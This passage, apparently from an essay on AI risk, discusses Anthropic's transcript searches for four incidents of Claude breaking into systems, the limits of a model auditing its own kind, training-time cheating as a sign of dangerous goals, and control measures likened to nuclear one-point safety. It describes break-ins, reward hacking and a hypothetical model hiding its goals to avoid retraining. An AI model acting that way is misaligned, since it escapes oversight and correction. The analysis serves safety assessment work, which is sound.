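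Anthropic's search for incidents like the four break-ins shows how hard it is to establish that something did not happen, even when it would have left a written record. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained the fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

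The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, but the total of 481 million is misleading as a number of trials. In about 98% of those transcripts, the first scan found no sign of internet access that called for a closer look, so most of them probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. Claude was also reviewing Claude's work, so it may have shared the blind spots of the model under review. The most important limit is that Anthropic was searching for break-ins, so it could not have found a goal that had not yet led to any action.

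Developers could instead look for more common behaviour that tends to accompany a dangerous goal. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes this reasoning to support tests like Gray Swan's. Faisal reports that in Anthropic's research, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high rate of cheating is therefore a useful warning. A low rate is weaker evidence of safety, because the system in the data-centre example would have no reason to cheat at small tasks if that might get it caught and retrained.

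Another reply is that developers do not have to rule out a dangerous goal if they can stop it from causing harm. One-point safety is similar, because it limits what can happen once the explosive has gone off. The equivalent for AI would be the probability of catastrophe given that a model has a dangerous goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* claims that catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If that means a probability of 60%, mitigation would fail in 40% of such cases, whereas the nuclear standard allows failure in only one in a million.
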